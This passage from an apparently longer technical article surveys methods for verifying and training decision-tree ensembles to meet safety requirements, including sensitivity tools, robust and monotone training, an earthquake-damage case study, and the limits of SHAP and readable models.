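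SMT solvers are often slow on large ensembles. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of an SMT method for comparison. It did not finish within the one-hour limit on eight of 13 models, including all those with 100 or more trees.

### Bounds that improve with time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, turned the problem into one about graphs. Each leaf is a dot, and a line joins two dots if their leaf regions overlap. A clique is a set of dots that are all joined to each other. A clique with one leaf from every tree is a possible combination, because the leaf regions are boxes, and boxes that all overlap in pairs have a point in common.

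For the robot, no line joins tree 1's leaf for speeds up to 1.5 to tree 2's leaf for speeds above 2.0. The method merges trees in small groups and keeps only combinations of joined leaves. Merging trees 1 and 2 gives three combined leaves with values of +0.2, +1.3 and +0.6. Adding tree 3's +0.1 to the lowest of these gives +0.3, which proves the requirement. Merging all the trees gives an exact answer, and stopping earlier still gives a valid bound.

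Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, found that this method often stalls after a few merges because each round takes much more computation than the last. It also spends time on merges that do not improve the bound. Their alternative, Veritas, adds one leaf at a time, always to the most promising partial combination.

Veritas looks for the highest possible output, but the same search finds the lowest if the signs are reversed. For the robot it would start from the bound of −0.4 and then choose a leaf of tree 1:

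- With the leaf for speeds up to 1.5, the lowest total still possible is −0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = +0.3.
- With the leaf for higher speeds, it is +0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = +0.7.

Neither choice can lead to a total of zero or less, so the search has proved the requirement after one step. Veritas can also give less weight to its estimate for the remaining trees, so that it completes a combination and finds a concrete input sooner. The search then gives both a lower and an upper bound, which move closer together as it continues. If the bounds for the lowest total were −0.2 and +0.4, the requirement would still be undecided.

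| Method | Result if it finishes | Result if it stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration in VoTE | exact | a counterexample, if it has found one |
| Mixed-integer programming | exact | usually bounds |
| SMT solver | exact | usually no answer |
| Clique method (Chen and colleagues) | exact | a bound |
| Veritas | exact | bounds on both sides, usually with a concrete input |

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on randomly generated questions about ensembles of 25 to 500 trees, with depths from 3 to 8. With 30 seconds for each question, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the clique method. On three of the four datasets, the gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most 50 per cent of the upper bound in more than 95 per cent of cases. Veritas is a clear improvement, but a gap of this size may be too wide for a safety proof.

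### Sensitivity and larger ensembles

Recent work has concentrated on sensitivity, which is whether changing one or a few chosen inputs can change the output while the others stay the same. If the robot's model also used the battery charge, engineers might require that changing the charge alone never changes whether the robot stops. A counterexample would be two situations that differ only in the charge but have different outputs. Researchers often study sensitivity as a question of fairness, with an attribute such as race in place of the battery charge.

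Ahmad and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a single chosen input, if trees can have a depth of 3. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to trees with only one test. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given target.

For example, take the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 12. Each number becomes a tree that contributes either that number or 0, depending on its own input. A fourth tree contributes −12.5 or −11.5, depending on the chosen input. Changing that input changes the sign of the total only if the other trees add up to exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do. A method that always checked sensitivity quickly would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

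The robot's three boosted trees also have only one test each, but its stopping requirement is easy to check. A program only has to find the lowest possible total. Because each tree tests either distance or speed, the program can find the lowest total for each separately and add the two.

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, translates the trees into weighted sums of yes-or-no variables. It rounds leaf values in the direction that makes violations easier to find, so rounding cannot produce a false "pass". However, a pass rules out only the changes in output that SensPB was set to search for. In their experiments, it searched for pairs of inputs between which the predicted probability went from at least 0.65 to at most 0.35. A model whose output changed from 0.6 to 0.4 could pass, although the robot would stop in one case and continue in the other.

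SensPB took 16 seconds on average, and about two minutes at most, to check an ensemble of 200 trees with a depth of 6 and ten inputs. That ensemble was trained on randomly generated data, so it may not be typical. On a physics dataset with 28 inputs, checking 100 trees of depth 8 took about 20 minutes on average, and some checks reached the one-hour limit. SensPB was much faster than Veritas on several models, but the comparison favours SensPB because Veritas does not directly solve the same problem.

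Varshney and colleagues report results for ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, using a faster form of mixed-integer programming. They tested 36 ensembles on 18 datasets. Their tool, SViM, can also search for counterexamples that resemble the training data. In an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, an ordinary search found two meaningless blobs that the model classified as a 3 and an 8. A search for counterexamples resembling the training data found two images that both looked like a 3, but the model confidently classified one of them as an 8. The second pair is much more useful for improving the model.

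For safety, though, an unusual counterexample may be the one that matters. The faulty corner of the robot's original tree may contain no records, so a search that avoids sparse regions could miss it. Finding nothing in such a search does not show that the requirement holds everywhere. A sensible order would be to look for realistic counterexamples while improving the model, then run the unrestricted check before release.

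*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the input space is sensitive, whereas the earlier tools look for a single pair. Its tool, XCount, uses all of an ensemble's thresholds to divide the input space into cells, and estimates how many of those cells are sensitive. With the settings used in the paper's experiments, the estimate has at least a 90 per cent chance of being within 10 per cent of the true count.

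XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within half an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as many as the next best method. The problems involved 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. XCount solved fewer than half of those with more than 400 thresholds. It handles smaller models than SViM, as expected, because counting is harder than finding one example.

The count can also mislead because the cells differ in size. The original robot tree's thresholds divide its rectangle into six cells, the smallest covering 3 per cent of the area and the largest 40 per cent. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 per cent of the input space. But 1 per cent of the cells could be a much larger or smaller share of the space, and the share of real applicants affected could differ from both.

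### Filtering the inputs that fail

Once a check has found the inputs that violate a requirement, a team can keep those inputs away from the model instead of changing it. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*. They extract the ranges of these inputs, turn them into a filter and use separate software for any input the filter catches. They tried the method on a house-price dataset.

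For the original robot tree, the filter would catch inputs in the faulty corner and the separate software would output "stop". For an ensemble, a tool can exclude the region around each counterexample it finds and search again until no violations remain. If it stops before then, the filter may not catch every violation.

A filter is useful when retraining is expensive or might introduce new faults. However, a large ensemble could have thousands of violation ranges, and the list would be out of date once the model was retrained. For the robot, a conventional rule that overrides the model is simpler and works with any model. Sato and colleagues' method is more useful when the requirement makes wrong outputs easy to recognise but doesn't specify the right one. For example, a requirement might set limits on an estimated price without fixing the price itself.

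### What a proof does not cover

The repaired tree meets its requirement, but the requirement is still too weak for fast approaches. Above a speed of 0.7, the tree outputs "stop" only at 2.0 metres or closer, which is too late at any speed above about 2.5 metres per second.

The tree is easy to check again against a better requirement, that the robot may continue only if the distance exceeds its stopping distance, which is 0.2*v* + *v*²/4 with the braking figures assumed earlier. In each leaf region that outputs "continue", the worst case is the corner with the shortest distance and the highest speed. For slow approaches, that corner is at 0.5 metres and 0.7 metres per second, where the robot needs only 0.26 metres to stop. For fast approaches, it is at 2.0 metres and 3 metres per second, where the robot needs 2.85 metres, so the tree fails the requirement. Raising the distance threshold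 from 2.0 to 2.85 metres fixes this.

Even the better requirement applies to one output at a time. After the robot brakes and its speed falls to 0.7, the tree may output "continue" again, so showing that the robot stops safely requires analyzing the whole control loop.

The proof does not cover wrong sensor data either, although the repaired tree happens to tolerate some errors. If a person is 0.9 metres away, the sensor reports 1.4 and the robot is approaching at 0.8 metres per second or more, the tree still outputs "stop". If the sensor reports 3.0, the tree outputs "continue". Many programs represent a missing reading as "not a number", and any comparison with that value counts as false. Both distance tests would then fail, and the robot would continue at every speed. The proof covers only distances between 0 and 5 metres, so it does not apply to this input.

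The software on the robot may also differ from the model in the proof. The nearest 32-bit number to 0.7 is slightly below 0.7, so a program that stores the threshold in 32 bits and the speed in 64 may send a speed of 0.7 to a different leaf. Confusing ≤ with < has the same effect. Neither error matters for the repaired tree because the requirement starts at 0.8, but either could matter if a threshold were right at the edge of a requirement.

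Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani matched VoTE's number format and order of calculation to those of the software that trained the models. Adding the trees' outputs and then dividing the sum can give a slightly different result from dividing each output first, which could change the decision when two classes are almost tied. A team should therefore verify the exact file it installs, and test the installed program at and just beside each threshold.

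The verification tool can also have faults. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani argue in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* that their method is simple enough for a tool based on it to be certified. Some results are easy to check independently. Anyone can run a reported counterexample through the installed model, and an engineer can confirm the proof for the robot's tree by hand. For a large ensemble with no reported violations, using a second tool that works differently is more practical than checking by hand.

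## Training trees so that they meet requirements

Verification finds a fault only after training. An engineer can repair the robot's tree by moving one threshold, but in an ensemble of several hundred trees, the same kind of repair can cause a new violation elsewhere. The alternative is to build the requirement into the learning algorithm. This restricts the models the algorithm can produce, which often reduces accuracy somewhat.

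### Splits that allow for sensor error

Suppose that the robot's output should stay correct when the sensor is wrong by up to 5 centimetres. In eight invented records, all at the same speed, the robot had to stop at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.58 metres, and could continue at 0.62, 1.20, 1.40 and 1.60. An ordinary learning program would choose a threshold of 0.60, which separates the two groups perfectly. But an error of 5 centimetres can move the records at 0.58 and 0.62 across that threshold, so its worst case is two mistakes. A threshold of 0.90 misclassifies the record at 0.62, but no record is close enough to cross it, so its worst case is one mistake. A robust splitting criterion scores each threshold by its worst case, so it ranks 0.90 above 0.60.

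Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90 score equally well, because each makes one mistake and sensor error cannot cause any more. The mistake at 0.90 is an unnecessary stop, whereas at 0.50 the robot drives on with an obstacle 0.58 metres away. A robust criterion of this kind does not distinguish between these mistakes, so the safety requirement must be checked separately.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares eight training methods on six datasets. Groot uses a robust splitting criterion in a random forest, and Robust Boost applies the same idea to boosted trees. The table gives each model's ordinary accuracy, followed by the share of test records it still classifies correctly under the most harmful change of a chosen size:

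| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Groot forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.77, then 0.10 | 0.77, then 0.76 | 0.78, then 0.78 |
| Malware | 0.58, then 0.41 | 0.59, then 0.58 | 0.60, then 0.60 |
| Radar signals | 0.92, then 0.83 | 0.94, then 0.92 | 0.92, then 0.90 |
| German credit | 0.73, then 0.70 | 0.70, then 0.69 | 0.73, then 0.72 |

Groot lost at most 0.03 of ordinary accuracy on any of the six datasets. It was much more robust than an ordinary forest on fraud and malware, but no more robust on three other datasets. For fraud, the researchers chose the size of the change so that it would overturn about 10 per cent of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, yet in the comparison it overturned nearly all of them. An ordinary forest's robustness may therefore depend heavily on its settings, and the gap on fraud may not be typical.

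Identical figures before and after the change, such as Robust Boost's on fraud and malware, are not always a good sign, because a model that almost always predicts the more common class would also produce them. A safety team should therefore check separately how many of the dangerous cases a robust model catches.

Robust training guarantees nothing about a particular input, so the researchers still had to verify each test record. Verifying Groot forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them. Verifying Robust Boost took less time than training it, but training it on the fraud data took 47 minutes, compared with 2.5 seconds for Groot.

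Ordinary regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, can also help. Naik and colleagues found that it reduced the number of input regions in which changing the chosen inputs altered the output.

A team can also leave training unchanged and choose from the trees that are nearly as accurate as the best one, called the Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether changes to the inputs that fool the best tree also fool the other trees. The trees whose predictions differed most from the best tree's were the hardest to fool. This may not help much with random sensor errors, because the changes were designed to fool one particular tree. But a team could search the set for a tree that meets its safety requirement, and any such tree would be nearly as accurate as the best one.

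### Ensembles that are quick to verify

Checking an ensemble is hard because its trees interact. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that vote. An input has the value 11 and can change by up to 2. One tree makes a mistake if the value falls to 10 or below, and another if it rises above 12. No single change can make both trees wrong, so the vote stays correct. A program that checked each tree separately would find that two of the three can make mistakes and wrongly report that the ensemble can fail.

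They train ensembles in which this cannot happen. If each input can change by at most *k*, an ensemble is "large-spread" when any two thresholds for the same input in different trees are more than 2*k* apart. A change can then cross thresholds for that input in at most one tree. For a sensor error of 5 centimetres, the distance thresholds in different trees must be more than 10 centimetres apart.

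The program can then check each tree separately, finding the smallest change to the input that leads to a wrong leaf. If fewer than half of the trees can be made to reach a wrong leaf, the ensemble is robust for that input. Otherwise, the program takes the trees that need the smallest changes, just enough of them for a majority, and adds up those changes. If the total is within the limit, the ensemble can fail. The running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

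To train such an ensemble, Calzavara and colleagues start from an ordinary forest with more trees than they need. They select trees whose thresholds rarely fall too close together, then move the remaining close thresholds apart by random amounts. Selecting trees was not enough on its own, because any two trees in their forests had some thresholds too close together. The procedure can fail to produce an ensemble of the required size.

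The results for 101 trees of depth 6, with the largest changes tested, were:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.96 | 0.92 | about 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Malware | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On the digits, large-spread training did not reduce accuracy, and verifying the whole test set took 129 seconds. An existing tool took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and still left 190 images undecided. But on malware, the share of wrong answers rose from 2 to 12 per cent. That is a large loss of accuracy in exchange for faster verification, although the loss is usually much smaller with smaller ensembles and smaller changes.

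Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, extended the method to boosted trees. Once a tree uses a threshold, their program bans nearby thresholds for the same input in all later trees. The loss of accuracy was only 0 to 0.03, probably because each new tree can correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The largest loss was on web spam, where accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.96.

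For boosted trees, fast verification is guaranteed only if every input can change by up to *k* independently of the others. If the limit applies to the total change instead, altering each tree's output uses up part of the limit and shifts the sum of the outputs by a different amount. Finding the combination that shifts the sum most within the limit is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. In practice, the program still checked 500 records in a few seconds.

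Large-spread ensembles suit requirements about small changes near a known input. The robot's stopping requirement covers a metre of distance, so the distance thresholds in different trees would have to be more than a metre apart, which few useful ensembles could satisfy.

### Poisoned training records

An attacker can also change a model by planting false records in its training data, which is known as data poisoning. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) presents Antidote, a tool that tries to prove that a prediction would be the same even if some of the records were false. For a tree that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that the tree would label a certain image a seven despite up to 192 poisoned records. The proof covers about 10^432 possible training sets, too many to check one by one.

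The proof applies to one input at a time and does not show that the prediction is correct. The proof is also harder to obtain when a leaf is based on very few records. One of the robot's leaves is based on only two, so a couple of false records could easily change its output.

### Monotone constraints

Engineers often know the direction of an effect but not its size. For example, the case for stopping the robot gets stronger as its speed towards an obstacle increases, and weaker as its distance from the obstacle increases. A monotone constraint builds this knowledge into training by requiring that the output never decrease, or never increase, as a given input increases.

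The three boosted trees from the verification example were trained without a monotone constraint on speed. The second tree added 0.5 to the total in favour of stopping at speeds up to 2.0 metres per second and subtracted 0.2 above that, so the total fell as the robot went faster. With the constraint, the learning program would have rejected this split because the faster side had the lower value.

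Besides rejecting splits, the program limits the leaf values, because a later split can undo the effect of an earlier one. The first tree contributed −0.3 up to a speed of 1.5 and +0.8 above it. If the program then split the faster side by distance, one of the new leaves might get a value of −0.5, which is lower than the value on the slower side. To prevent this, the program can take the midpoint, 0.25, and require every later leaf on the slower side to stay at or below it and every later leaf on the faster side to stay at or above it. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) reports that the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and LightGBM mainly use limits of this kind, while CatBoost adjusts the leaf values after each round of training.

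If every tree's output rises with speed, so does their sum. The guarantee therefore holds for all inputs, including those far from any training record, but it covers only the direction of the effect. The robot's original tree fails its safety requirement even though it already satisfies both constraints. A higher speed or a shorter distance never changes its output from "stop" to "continue".

Monotone constraints make that requirement easy to check. Within the requirement's box, the case for stopping is weakest at the longest distance and the lowest speed, *d* = 1.0 and *v* = 0.8. If a monotone model outputs "stop" at that point, it does so everywhere in the box, so a single test proves that the model meets the requirement, even for an ensemble of a thousand trees.

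Koklev measured the cost of monotone constraints on five credit datasets with three boosted-tree programs, tuning the constrained and unconstrained models in the same way. The table shows the average relative loss of AUC and the average relative rise in the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities:

| Dataset | Training records | Constrained inputs | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
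|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Koklev concludes that the constraints barely reduce performance on large datasets and reduce it most on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. This is plausible, but Polish Bankruptcy is the only dataset of the second kind. It is also the dataset most like a safety problem, because fewer than 5 per cent of the companies failed. The small loss of AUC is misleading here, because the loss was between 14 and 16 per cent on a measure that emphasises finding such rare cases.

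### Four rules for earthquake damage

The cost can be much higher, and the constraints may still not be enough. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict where an earthquake will make wet ground slide sideways towards a riverbank or other open edge, called a free face. Such movement breaks pipes and foundations. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the ground spread at 42 per cent of them. The models have four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope and peak ground acceleration, a measure of how strong the shaking is. Kumar wrote four rules for them:

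- **Rule A:** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, do not predict spreading.
- **Rule B:** Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **Rule C:** If the free face is more than 2.5 kilometres away and the acceleration is below 0.35 g, do not predict spreading.
- **Rule D:** The same as rule C, but only where the slope is below 0.1 per cent.

Any model that meets rule C also meets rule D, so there are really only three independent rules.

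Kumar trained XGBoost models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). An EBM adds up one curve for each input and, optionally, small tables for pairs of inputs. Kumar then checked the rules, mostly with an SMT solver:

| Model | Accuracy | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| XGBoost, monotone in depth, distance and shaking | 69.3% | broken | met | broken | broken |
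| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | broken | met | broken | broken |
| EBM, monotone in all four inputs | 67.2% | broken | met | met | met |

Testing would have missed some of these failures. Checking the unconstrained XGBoost model at 1.6 billion grid points revealed no violation of rule C, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds.

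A monotone constraint determines which of two situations that differ in one input may get the higher score. Rule C instead limits the score itself, and only when two conditions hold together. Suppose a model predicts spreading when its score is above zero. A site far from any free face gets −0.4 for distance and −0.3 for weak shaking, but +0.5 for shallow groundwater and +0.4 for a steep slope. The total is +0.2, so the model breaks rule C even though every effect has the right direction. A larger penalty for distance would fix this site, but in a model that only adds separate effects, it would also lower the score of distant sites with strong shaking, which rule C does not cover. Trees can combine the two conditions, but a monotone constraint does not make them do so. Rule A has only one condition, but it also limits the score itself, so a model that satisfies the monotone constraints can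 still break it.

The last EBM met rules C and D, but its constraints did not guarantee this, so Kumar had to check with the solver. Kumar says this model breaks rule A only by a thin margin, because the predicted probability in the solver's counterexample was 50.3 per cent. However, the solver returns any violation it finds, which may not be the worst. For the unconstrained XGBoost model, Kumar gives one violation of rule A at 52 per cent and another at 91 per cent. In the constrained EBM, stronger shaking and a steeper slope can only raise the score, so its worst violation may be well above 50.3 per cent.

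A simpler remedy for rules A, C and D is to add conventional code that caps the score at zero whenever their conditions hold. Kumar mentions such a cap as a possible extension. With it, the monotone XGBoost model would meet all four rules, because the cap never makes the score fall as shaking gets stronger. The ground did not spread at any of the four training sites that rule C covers, so a cap for that rule would add no errors on the training data.

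### How far the Christchurch result generalises

Kumar also compared 33 variants of these models and found none with both more than 80 per cent accuracy and full compliance. Kumar tested only rule B, on 120 sampled combinations of the other inputs. That is enough to support the conclusion, since a model that breaks rule B cannot comply fully, but it does not show how the variants did on the other rules. A model that never predicts spreading is useless, yet it meets all four rules and is right at 58 per cent of the sites, only about nine percentage points less than the most constrained EBM.

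Most of the lost accuracy comes from rule B, since constraining shaking alone lowered the EBM's accuracy by 9.6 points. All the data come from one earthquake, so differences in shaking are partly differences in location. If the ground happened to be firmer in some areas that shook harder, an unconstrained model could learn that pattern and use it to predict neighbouring sites correctly, but the pattern would be little help in another city. Some of the 13 points that XGBoost lost may therefore be accuracy that it would not have had in the next earthquake. This could be tested with data from a second earthquake.

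Kumar points out that the thresholds are specific to Christchurch, and some of the results depend on them more than others. The unconstrained XGBoost model broke rule A at every depth limit Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres, so breaking that rule is a real weakness. It broke rule C only between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from a free face, and would apparently have passed if Kumar had set the limit 5 metres farther out. Rule C also covers a part of the input space with almost no data, and only one training site meets the conditions of rule D.

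The size of the accuracy loss is therefore a poor guide to other projects, and Koklev's results show that it can be close to zero. The limits of monotone constraints apply more generally, because they follow from how the constraints are defined and not from the Christchurch data.

### An importance score that misses the violation

Kumar also tested whether an engineer could have found the violations with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. At one site, the unconstrained XGBoost model broke rule A by giving spreading a probability of 91 per cent although the groundwater was 5.65 metres deep. SHAP attributed +1.67 of the score to distance, +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope and −0.12 to groundwater depth. An engineer would probably find this explanation reasonable, since the shaking was strong and the ground sloped towards a fairly close free face.

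SHAP ranked groundwater depth last of the four inputs, although depth should have ruled out spreading. The ranking correctly showed that depth had little effect on the model's prediction, and that small effect was the fault. To notice it, the engineer would already have to know rule A and look for an input with too little influence, but a ranking by importance draws attention to the most influential inputs.

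## Whether a readable model is a safer model

Engineers rely on importance scores such as SHAP because nobody can read a large ensemble directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when a decision can seriously harm people, developers should use a model that people can read, such as a small tree or a short list of rules, rather than an opaque model with a second model to explain it.

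### The case for readable models

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People usually explain a black box with a simpler model that imitates it. In Rudin's words, such explanations "must be wrong", because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. A copy with 90 per cent fidelity differs from the original on a tenth of the inputs, and its reader cannot tell which inputs those are.

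A much closer copy could still hide a dangerous fault in the original tree. The faulty corner of the robot's tree covers 0.7 per cent of its rectangle of inputs. A copy that stopped the robot there and matched the tree everywhere else would have a fidelity of 99.3 per cent, but a reviewer who read only the copy would miss the fault.

A copy can also produce the same outputs as the original for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that the American justice system uses to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a copy can use race where the original uses only the other two. Rudin thinks this may be what happened.

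A reviewer may notice an absurd rule in a readable model before it is released. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recounts a 2015 finding by Caruana and colleagues that a medical risk model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of complications. The model did not account for the more aggressive care that asthma patients typically get. In a small tree, this mistake could appear as a single branch, which a doctor would probably question, but it would be much harder to see in a random forest.

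However, many faults do not look absurd. Under its faulty rule, the robot continues when the distance is above 0.5 metres and the speed is at most 1.0 metre per second. The rule sounds reasonable, and a reviewer would need the safety requirement or the braking figures to see that it is wrong.

Simple models also give people fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1 per cent of them, independently of each other, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does. At the same error rate, about 2 per cent of forms with two inputs would contain a mistake. A judge reading the three rules could also see that they ignore the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know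 this.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that complicated models are always more accurate, particularly for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Many developers choose such models because they expect greater accuracy. On Rudin's project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because the team could find errors in the data and correct false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

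Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason to try a readable model first, but a readable model may not be accurate enough. A less accurate model can be more dangerous even if reviewers understand it perfectly.

### What a reviewer can read

A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves and 15 tests. A forest of 500 such trees has up to 8,000 leaves. At one minute per leaf, a reviewer could read the tree in about 16 minutes but would need more than three working weeks for the forest. Even then, the reviewer would not know what the forest does, because its output depends on how the leaves combine.

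Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold at most seven items in mind at once, give or take two. A path with four tests is within this limit but a list of 16 leaves exceeds it, so a reviewer has to read even the small tree one path at a time and can overlook how the paths relate to each other.

Blockeel and colleagues distinguish four things a person might understand: the whole model, some aspect of it such as which inputs matter, a single prediction, and the reasoning process behind a prediction. They consider random forests highly interpretable in terms of which inputs matter and the reasoning process. But a reviewer who wants to find every absurd rule has to understand the whole model.

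### The decision path

A single output can be explained in three ways, each of which guarantees something different. Suppose the robot's original tree receives a distance of 2.5 metres and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, and outputs "continue".

The decision path is an exact record of the tree's calculation. It shows that the tree chose "continue" because the distance was above 0.5 and the speed was at most 1.0. This explanation also sounds sensible, since it suggests that the robot may continue because it is moving slowly.

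The speed test is redundant here. If the speed were above 1.0, the tree would test whether the distance is at most 2.0, which it is not, and still output "continue". At 2.5 metres the robot continues at every speed, including 3 metres per second, at which it needs 2.85 metres to stop. The path does not show this danger. Even a tree this small can have redundant tests in its paths, and longer paths can contain more of them.

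### Formal explanations

A formal explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take within their stated ranges. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any input would lose the guarantee. Kumar credits Ignatiev and colleagues with developing such explanations for machine learning.

A program can find one for the robot as follows:

1. Fix both inputs at their actual values.
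2. Let the speed vary, and check whether the tree can still reach a leaf that outputs "stop". It cannot, so leave the speed out of the explanation.
3. Let the distance vary as well. The tree can now reach "stop", so put the distance back.

The explanation is that a distance of 2.5 metres is sufficient for "continue". An engineer who knows the braking figures should find this alarming, because whether it is safe to continue at that distance depends on speed.

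A minimal set can be larger than the smallest possible one. Suppose a robot stops if the floor is wet, or if an obstacle is near and the approach is fast. When all three conditions hold, the wet floor alone is a sufficient explanation. The near obstacle and the fast approach together are another, and neither can be removed. The procedure above can return either set, depending on the order in which it frees the inputs. A program has to search further to find the smallest one.

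Each check on a single tree only requires going through its leaves, but on an ensemble it is a verification problem that can take a long time. A formal explanation guarantees only that the model gives a particular output, which may still be wrong.

### Importance scores

SHAP divides the difference between a model's output and its average output among the inputs. For a model with *M* inputs, the share of input *i* is

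$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big),$$

where *F* is the set of all inputs and *f*(*S*) is the average output when only the inputs in *S* are known. With two inputs, this means measuring how much an input changes the average when it becomes known first and when it becomes known second, then taking the mean of the two changes.

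Let "continue" count as 1 and "stop" as 0, and suppose that distances and speeds are independent and spread evenly over their ranges. For the same input as before, the averages are:

| Known inputs | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Distance of 2.5 metres | 1.00 |
| Speed of 0.5 metres per second | 0.90 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The speed adds 0.20 if it becomes known first and nothing if second, so its share is the average, 0.10. The distance's share is (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. The shares add up to 0.30, as SHAP guarantees, but a third of that total is attributed to the speed, which cannot affect the output at this distance.

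SHAP can also make the opposite error and give no importance to an input that matters. Suppose that five out of every seven approaches are at 1.0 metre per second or slower, which makes the average output 0.814. In the faulty corner, at 0.8 metres and 0.9 metres per second, adding the distance first lowers the average by 0.100 to 0.714, while adding it after the speed raises the average by 0.100, from 0.900 to 1. These changes cancel, so SHAP gives the distance an importance of exactly zero, even though the tree would stop at 0.4 metres and the same speed. If speeds were spread evenly, the distance's importance would be −0.13 for the same tree and input.

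Kumar reports that Huang and Marques-Silva proved that SHAP can give importance to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones. An input is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal explanation of the output. Both errors occur even in the robot's tree, because SHAP averages over other situations, while a formal explanation concerns the output in the current situation.

Importance scores can still lead an engineer to a real fault. Before Kumar's study of earthquake damage, Hsiao and colleagues applied SHAP to an XGBoost model trained on the same Christchurch data. They found that stronger shaking sometimes lowered the predicted risk. An engineer can check whether the model really does this by running it on two cases that differ only in shaking. But a SHAP analysis that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model has no fault.

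Hsiao and colleagues later used a more readable model, an explainable boosting machine. Its readability let them notice a dip near 0.42 g in the curve for shaking and replace the curve with a steadily rising one, which lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. However, an engineer who reads the curves one at a time could easily miss a violation that depends on their sum, like some of those Kumar found.

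### Explaining collision risk

In *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety* (2021), Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues trained decision trees and random forests to predict the risk that other road users pose to a self-driving car. They used only roughly two hours of data, the first 300 scenes of about 25 seconds each, from a Lyft collection of 1,118 hours of driving by 20 vehicles.

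The models had two tasks. One was to predict whether another road user would be within 10 metres of the car after one, three or five seconds, which counted as high risk. The other was to predict a risk score that rises as this future distance shrinks. The table gives the AUC for the first task and R² for the second, where an R² of 1 means perfect prediction:

| Time ahead | AUC, tree | AUC, forest | R², tree | R², forest |
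|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 3 seconds | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 5 seconds | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The single tree was almost as good as the forest at classifying risk three or five seconds ahead, but much worse at predicting the score. Choosing a readable model can therefore reduce performance much more on one task than on another, even with the same data. The results may all overstate performance somewhat, because the paper does not make clear whether moments from the same scene could appear in both the training and the test data.

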